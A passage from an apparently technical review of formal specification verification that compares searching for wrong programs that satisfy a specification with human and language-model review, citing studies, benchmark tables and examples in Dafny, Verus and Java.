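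Preconditions can be too strict in the same way. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) describes a method that looks for inputs that the proposed precondition rejects but the program runs on successfully. In its example, one such input has an empty third array, which shows that a restriction on that array's length was unnecessary. A model then loosens the precondition. The model's first revision looked suspiciously simple, which is a good reason to check after every loosening that the precondition still rejects bad inputs.

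### Do the wrong programs help?

Agrawal tested repair on 16 Verus tasks, the 12 from the attack experiment and four more. Claude Sonnet 5 made three independent attempts to implement each specification, producing 48 programs. Of these, 42 verified against the weakened specifications, but only 14 still verified after the missing postcondition was restored.

This happened even though the implementer had the task description and some of the official tests as well as the weakened specification. However, some of the other 28 programs may have been correct but written in a form that Verus couldn't prove.

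For the repairs, the model received the task description, the weakened specification and an attacker's program, along with a test input, the expected output and the program's output. The prompt asked for a minimal change that would reject this program and similar ones while keeping correct implementations. Agrawal compared programs from three attack runs, with these results:

| Specification given to the implementer | Successes, out of 48 |
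|---|---|
| Weakened | 14 |
| Repaired, using the attacker that received feedback | 30 |
| Repaired, using independent attempts | 37 |
| Repaired, using a second run of independent attempts | 39 |
| Intended | 44 |

The difference between 37 and 39 is too small to mean anything, since both runs used the same method of attack. Four attempts failed even with the intended specification, so some failures must have happened because the programs were hard to write.

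The feedback-driven attacker's 30 successes are harder to interpret. It had one fewer success than the best repair condition on nine tasks and the same number on the other seven. On three tasks that attacker had produced at most one confirmed wrong program, and the repair used its best candidate even if it was unconfirmed. Judging by the per-task results, this can account for at most two of the nine lost attempts. Perhaps feedback pushed the attacker towards programs with narrower mistakes, which led to narrower repairs, but the experiment didn't test that.

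Every condition that repaired a specification used an attacker's program. The repair prompt also described the specification as weakened and included the original task, so a capable model might have restored the missing clause from that information alone. The increase from 14 to 37 or 39 therefore measures the effect of the whole repair procedure, and how much the wrong program contributed is unknown.

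*SkillForge* (2026), a system for generating verified Dafny programs, has a prompt that could serve as the missing comparison. The prompt gives the model the program, the task description and a diagnosis of the error, but no wrong program, and instructs it to strengthen the specification without changing the program's body. Running both prompts on the same weakened specifications would help isolate the effect of including the wrong program.

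Agrawal also judged the repairs only by the implementations that followed, and did not search again for wrong programs that satisfied the repaired specifications. On two tasks, all three attempts succeeded even with the weakened specification, so success after the repair is little evidence that the repaired specification rules out the wrong program.

### Which clause, and in which direction?

A specification that allows wrong programs may also reject valid inputs, and finding those programs won't reveal this second fault. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks specifications for Java methods for both faults.

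Their example is a method called `changeCase`, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this specification:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The method verifies, but the postcondition lets "b" become any capital letter and doesn't restrict the result when the input is a capital letter. The precondition also rejects "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The author has to strengthen the postcondition and loosen the precondition.

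A mutation score gives little help to someone trying to repair a specification. The FormalBench benchmark makes 33 mutants of `changeCase` and gives the specification a score of 0.36. Removing the bad precondition raises the score only to 0.39, and the increase comes from a mutant that failed because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check. A perfect specification would score 0.94, because two of the mutants are equivalent to the original method. If an attempted repair makes the original method fail verification, the author needs guidance, but FormalBench assigns no score.

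Spec-Harness produces four scores:

| What it checks | A low score suggests |
|---|---|
| the postcondition accepts correct outputs | correct the postcondition, which rejects right answers |
| the postcondition rejects altered outputs | strengthen the postcondition |
| the precondition accepts inputs the method can handle | loosen the precondition |
| the precondition rejects inputs on which the method fails | tighten the precondition |

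For each check, the tool replaces the method's body with a fixed input and, for a postcondition, a fixed output. The verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts these values and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the case out, so the verifier's failure to decide never counts against the specification. For `changeCase`, changing the output for "b" from "B" to "C" would lower the second score, and the input "+" would lower the third.

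Misu and colleagues applied the tool to 14,934 specifications that had already verified. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Houdini, an older tool, had the highest verification rate, 94% on one benchmark, but it produced a specification that met both thresholds for only 2% of that benchmark's tasks. Houdini discards the clauses that the verifier refutes, but the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Among Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid test input. The same could happen in a repair loop that blocks each separating input by tightening the precondition.

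Two doctoral students also rated 100 specifications without seeing the scores. The tool's combined postcondition test matched their overall judgement in 67 cases. On the 55 specifications that FormalBench could score, its mutation score had a correlation of 0.72 with the students' completeness ratings, compared with 0.45 for the new postcondition score. Mutation scores may therefore be good enough for ranking specifications, even if they are little help in repairing them.

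Misu and colleagues then gave three coding agents the four scores while the agents wrote specifications. In the table below, a specification counts as adequate if it verifies and reaches both postcondition thresholds on tests that the agent never saw. Each pair gives the percentage of 120 tasks, first without the scores and then with them.

| Agent and benchmark | Adequate | Verified |
|---|---|---|
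| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52 → 62 | 86 → 74 |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60 → 75 | 88 → 88 |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57 → 63 | 90 → 88 |
| Claude Code, FormalBench sample | 23 → 28 | 68 → 45 |
| Codex, FormalBench sample | 25 → 41 | 74 → 69 |
| VeriAct, FormalBench sample | 25 → 28 | 87 → 68 |

All three agents improved on both benchmarks, though only Codex's two gains and Claude Code's gain on SpecGenBench were statistically significant. In most cases, fewer specifications verified, as happened in *Re:Form* when training rewarded stronger specifications. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the tool's target but didn't verify.

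The agents saw only the scores, not the altered outputs behind them, so this experiment can't show whether seeing a wrong output would have helped more. The correct outputs all came from running a reference program, so any wrong output caused by a bug in that program would count as correct. The tool also treats every altered output as wrong. A specification that deliberately accepts any shortest path could therefore lose points, and an agent trying to raise the score would then rule out paths that the specification's author meant to allow.

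## How attacks on specifications compare with human review

The main argument for human review of specifications is that people can compare the formal text with what somebody wants. They may notice that the specification describes a different task from the one requested, or that the request itself is a mistake.

Goldweber and colleagues cite developers of verified systems who argue that people can inspect a specification thoroughly because it is usually small compared with the program and the proof. For example, the reviewer of a sorting routine's specification has only a few clauses to read, however long the proof is.

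Goldweber and colleagues doubt that human review is enough, because experts make mistakes in specifications too, and as verification spreads, more of the people writing them will be beginners. Manual inspection missed the fault at Notional Finance. A reviewer who approves a specification also leaves only an opinion, and may tire halfway through a long list. A successful attack produces a program and an input that anyone can run, and the specification's author can rerun them after every change.

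### Human labels checked against certificates

Silva and colleagues come closest to a comparison with human review. Their certificates prove whether a specification allows one output per input or several. The team certified 218 methods from Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of Dafny programs that the language models GPT-4 and PaLM 2 wrote for short programming tasks. Human annotators had already labelled whether each specification captured the task description.

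| | Certified weak | Certified strong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators said weak | 32 | 1 |
| Annotators said strong | 19 | 166 |

The annotators recognised 32 of the 51 weak specifications and called the other 19 (37%) strong. With so few cases, the underlying rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 25% to 51%. Their approval was still somewhat informative, since 10% of the 185 specifications they called strong were weak, compared with 23% of all 218.

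Mutation search exposed 50 of the 51 weak specifications (98%), but this overstates how well the method works, because Silva and colleagues designed their nine new mutation operators by studying the same collection. Eight of the 50 required the new operators, mostly because those operators change the order of elements in a list. The older operators alone would have exposed 42 of the 51 (82%), which is still better than the annotators' 63%.

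The annotators judged whether a specification matched a task, not whether it permitted only one output. If a task has several right answers, they could correctly approve a specification that allows all of them. So at most 19 of their approvals were mistakes.

The choice of methods also excludes some faults that only human reviewers could have caught. Silva and colleagues left out the specifications that the annotators had labelled "wrong" because the program had nothing to do with the task. If such a specification allows exactly one output, a search for a second one finds nothing.

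One fault of this kind remained. The annotators had labelled a specification weak, but the certificate proved it strong. The specification allowed only one behaviour, but it was not the one in the task description. The label was therefore wrong by the definition of strength, though the annotators were right about what a user would care about.

### Labels that record how a specification was written

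In the same study, certificates show that 252 of the 359 single-method files labeled "strong" in VeriEquivBench (70.2%) have weak specifications. Because a process run by a language model produced the labels, this figure is easy to misuse as evidence that model reviewers do terribly.

But the benchmark labelled these specifications strong or weak according to the step that produced them. No model reviewed them, and nobody had to read them to assign the labels. For each task, a model first translated the description directly into a specification, which the benchmark labelled strong whether or not any program verified against it. The model then received that specification, the description and a Python solution, and wrote a verified Dafny program, whose specification the benchmark labelled weak.

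A specification labeled "weak" can be better than its "strong" counterpart. Of 1,175 single-method specifications labeled "weak", 88 turned out to be strong. Two of the researchers independently compared a random ten of these with their task descriptions, and both found that all ten matched. In four cases the "weak" specification had the same postconditions as its "strong" counterpart, and in five others the "strong" counterpart had no postcondition.

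The rate for the whole benchmark is no better as evidence about reviewers, because every method has the same label as its file, and more than half of the 3,692 methods come from files with several methods.

### How accurately people read formulas

A reviewer has to understand a formula before judging it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, the notation used for the circuit property G(request ⇒ F serviced). The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

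The participants were university students who had taken lectures on the logic and researchers who had seen it before. Most of the researchers worked at least partly in formal methods. Participants answered short questions that involved translating either a formula into English or an English sentence into a formula. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
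|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year | 24% | 47% |

Every group found reading easier than writing, which is encouraging if a second person is to check an author's work. But the researchers still got about one in seven readings wrong.

The flaws a reviewer would miss depend on whether they read the specification as stronger or weaker than it is. In one formula, R ⇒ X(X(X(R))), R means that a red light is on and X means "in the next state". The formula requires that if the light is on at the start, it is on again three states later. Four researchers misread this as a rule for every moment, which would need a G ("always") in front. A reviewer who made this mistake would think the specification guarantees more than it does and would miss the gap.

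Other misreadings lead to false alarms. The formula x U y ("x until y") requires y to happen eventually and x to hold up to that point. About half of the 57 students misread it as allowing y never to happen. A reviewer who made the same mistake would report that the formula doesn't guarantee y, when it does.

In a third kind of question, Greenman and colleagues showed a formula with a specific sequence of states and asked whether the sequence satisfied it. Only 4 of the researchers' 116 answers had errors, while the 57 students made errors in 64 of 513 answers (12%). Luck explains some of the improvement, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Still, people may well judge a formula more reliably when they have a concrete case to consider, and an attacker can supply one.

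The participants read isolated formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. They did not have to compare a specification with a request and find faults, so the 15% is not a rate of missed faults. Dafny's postconditions also use a different notation, which may be easier or harder to read.

### Rebuilding one document from another

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 for part of the reviewer's job. The tool takes a program, its specification and a description in English, and checks whether all three agree. Dafny first verifies the program against the specification. In each of the five remaining checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three using only one of the others, and the tool compares the result with the original. It compares specifications by proof in Dafny, programs by running them on five test inputs, and descriptions by asking GPT-4. The tool accepts an example only if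 it passes every check.

The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each that still verified. The tool ran each check up to ten times and accepted 52 of the 60 correct examples and none of the 240 faulty ones.

The individual checks are more informative than the total. The table gives the percentage of examples that each check rejected.

| What GPT-4 rebuilt | Correct example | Specification weakened | Specification and description both weakened |
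|---|---|---|---|
| the specification, from the description | 12 | 100 | 50 |
| the program, from the specification | 5 | 27 | 35 |
| the description, from the specification | 0 | 22 | 7 |
| the description, from the program | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| the program, from the description | 7 | 7 | 30 |

The check in the first row works like a careful reviewer who reads the request, writes an independent specification and has the verifier compare the two. It caught every weakened specification but also rejected seven of the 60 correct ones. Sun and colleagues attribute these rejections mainly to GPT-4's mistakes in Dafny syntax.

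The check in the second row starts from the specification alone, as an attacker might, and it missed almost three quarters of the weakened specifications. Given an incomplete specification, GPT-4 usually wrote the program that the specification's author intended, so the comparison showed no difference. For instance, a model given a specification that requires only a sorted output will very likely write an ordinary sorting routine, whereas an attacker has instructions to look for some other program that meets the specification.

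In the last column, the description has the same omission as the specification. Comparing the two then works only half the time, and the program is the best source of information because it still performs the full task. A human reviewer who had only the incomplete description and the specification would have the same difficulty.

GPT-4 was also lenient when it compared two English descriptions. It detected contradictions but often missed omissions. This is a serious limitation for reviewing specifications, because an omission can be a specification's only fault.

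The faults in these variants were deliberate, but Sun and colleagues also tried the tool on 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Seventeen were outside its scope. It rejected nine of the other 33, and three of those rejections were false alarms. Of the six programs with real errors, five had a precondition that contradicted the description and one had a trivial postcondition. A search for wrong programs would probably have found only the trivial postcondition, because finding the contradictions requires reading the description.

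### A model judging its own specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* measures how often a model reviewer approves a faulty specification. For each of 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, a model writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The benchmark then runs them on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and wrong outputs.

Many of the difficult examples come from Codeforces contestants, who try to break each other's solutions by proposing inputs that make them fail, called hacks. Hacks target programs, but the wrong outputs they produced are also good tests of a specification. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid input and correct output for 76.6% of the problems, but they also rejected every invalid input and wrong output for only 57.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the six models, with 77.8% on the full set of tests.

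The researchers then had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, except those that didn't compile. They gave it each specification with the problem statement and a few tests.

| | Specification passed every test | Specification failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications (26%). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed the tests (8%), though some of those rejections may have been right, because the tests can't cover every case. The same model served as author and judge, so the judge may have repeated the author's errors, and a different model might do better.

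Comparing this 26% with the annotators' 37% does not establish that models review better than people, because the specifications and the standards both differed. The annotators' labels were checked against proofs about every possible output, whereas the model's verdicts were checked against a finite set of examples that included invalid inputs.

One of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications has a fault that a human reviewer could miss. The task is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle and minimize P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. The model defined a helper function, `score_leq`, that compares two rectangles by P²/S, but the postcondition never calls it, so the specification accepts any rectangle made from the available sticks. Somebody skimming the specification could see the helper and assume that it covers the requirement. Testing the specification on a contestant's wrong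 answer exposes the gap immediately. That answer uses sticks of length 9, 9, 15 and 15, which give about 17.1, although the list also contains four sticks of length 1, which give 16.

The model may have understood the task despite these mistakes. For 187 problems in *Verus-SpecGym* with a single right answer per input, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a faulty specification and also tried to write a Python program. It solved 153 of them in Python. Running such a program and checking whether the specification accepts its outputs and rejects others could therefore be a better use of the model than asking it to judge the specification.

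### Which faults each method can find

Attacks and human reviews tend to find different faults, so the detection rate of either depends on which faults the specifications contain.

| Fault | Search for a wrong program | Other ways to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A clause is missing | well suited, and produces an example | a reader may notice, but has to think of something that isn't there |
| A clause fixes the wrong output | a search for a second output finds nothing | an ordinary test, or a reader who checks the output against the request |
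| A clause rejects right answers | finds nothing | a correct example, or a failed proof |
| The precondition is too strict | finds nothing | a valid input that it rejects |
| A whole requirement is missing | works only if the attacker starts from the request | a reader who lists the requirements and looks for each one |

Attacks compare best with human reviewers at finding missing clauses. When Xie and colleagues ran wrong outputs through specifications that people had already reviewed, they found 60 incomplete postconditions. But this order favours the attack. The reviewers had already fixed the faults they noticed, so all 60 were ones they had missed. If the attack had gone first, the reviewers might have found faults that it missed.

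A search for weaknesses in a specification can easily miss a clause that requires the wrong output. An ordinary test can still expose the error, because any program that verifies will give the wrong answer. The error is harder to catch when all the tests were derived from the specification.

Goldweber and colleagues give an example of a clause that rejects correct outputs. Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to equal the input, rather than to contain the same elements. Programs can then satisfy it only on inputs that are already sorted. A correct sorting routine will never verify, and the developer may spend hours looking for the fault in the program or the proof. Checking the specification against one correct example, such as input [3,1,2] with output [1,2,3], would show that the fault is in the specification.

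Correct examples can also expose errors in specifications that are much harder to read. In one *Verus-SpecGym* problem, the answer is the number of points with integer coordinates inside at least one of several circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a long specification that builds, sorts and merges intervals. The specification rejected the correct answer, 13, for a case with two circles, one inside the other. Most reviewers would find it easier to count 13 points than to trace the error through the interval merging.

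A strict precondition makes an attack harder because it leaves fewer inputs on which two programs can differ. Suppose a search routine should accept any sorted list, but the precondition requires each element to be larger than the one before. The proof then covers no list with repeated values, such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A reader who knows what was requested may spot the wrong comparison sign. Goldweber and colleagues can also look for this fault automatically by running their specification mutation in reverse. They loosen the precondition, and if the program still verifies, the original may have excluded inputs unnecessarily.

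People have their clearest advantage over attacks in finding missing requirements. In *SWE-Proof*, auditors who had read the issue found far more specifications with a missing requirement than with a gap in the functions they covered, though the auditors were language models, so this isn't evidence of human skill. Some requirements aren't in the written task description either, so a reviewer has to ask about them. For example, whether IronFleet's specification should have ruled out executing a request twice depended on what the people building on it expected.

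### False alarms

Reviewers in these studies mostly erred by approving too much. The annotators of Dafny-Synthesis labelled 33 specifications weak. Of these, 32 did allow a second output and the other required the wrong behaviour, so none was an obvious false alarm. GPT-5.3-Codex also tended to approve too much, and 85% of its rejections were correct according to the benchmark's tests.

Attacks, by contrast, tend to report harmless findings along with real flaws. An attacker will report a harmless tie between two equally short paths as readily as a missing clause, and mutation tools that don't run the surviving mutants also report equivalent mutants.

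Attacks and human review err in opposite directions, so it makes sense to combine them. An attacker can find the second output, and a person can then decide whether it matters. For the ladder specification, the person would only have to choose between adding 462 rungs and adding none, which requires no knowledge of Dafny.

A certificate of strength simplifies human review. The reviewer only has to decide whether the one permitted output is right, without considering what else the specification might allow. The two researchers who compared ten certified specifications with their task descriptions had this simpler task, and they agreed on all ten. But the comparison was small and had no control group, so it can't show that the certificates made their reading more accurate.

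### Time and money

The computing time attacks need is well documented, but the time people need to read specifications is not. Silva and colleagues don't report how long the Dafny-Synthesis annotators spent. Greenman and colleagues' study gives a very rough idea. Its 57 students took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions, or about five minutes per question, including time spent writing answers and any time the browser sat idle. At that rate, one person would need about 320 hours to review the 3,910 methods that DafnyCert processed in 58 hours of computing. A specialist might be much faster on simple specifications and much slower on one like QBFT, where understanding the system took most of the effort.

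The comparison also depends on the number of specifications. A single important contract justifies a few hours of an expert's time, and the expert may find a missing requirement that no search would. Nobody is going to read thousands of training problems, so the practical choice for those is between an automatic check and no check.

### What a direct trial would need

None of these studies gave people and attackers the same specifications, the same information and a fixed budget, then counted the faults each found. A useful trial would include all five kinds of fault in the table above, plus some specifications without faults to measure false alarms. It would give every participant, human or machine, the original request.

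Such a study would also need a third group of reviewers who see the attacker's programs and outputs while they read. The results with concrete sequences of states suggest that this group would do best, but it could do worse on some faults, because a reviewer who has just dealt with three wrong programs may stop looking for a requirement that no program could have exposed.

The scoring would have to depend on whether a finding matters to the person who made the request. Otherwise, reviewers would lose points for correctly ignoring harmless ties.
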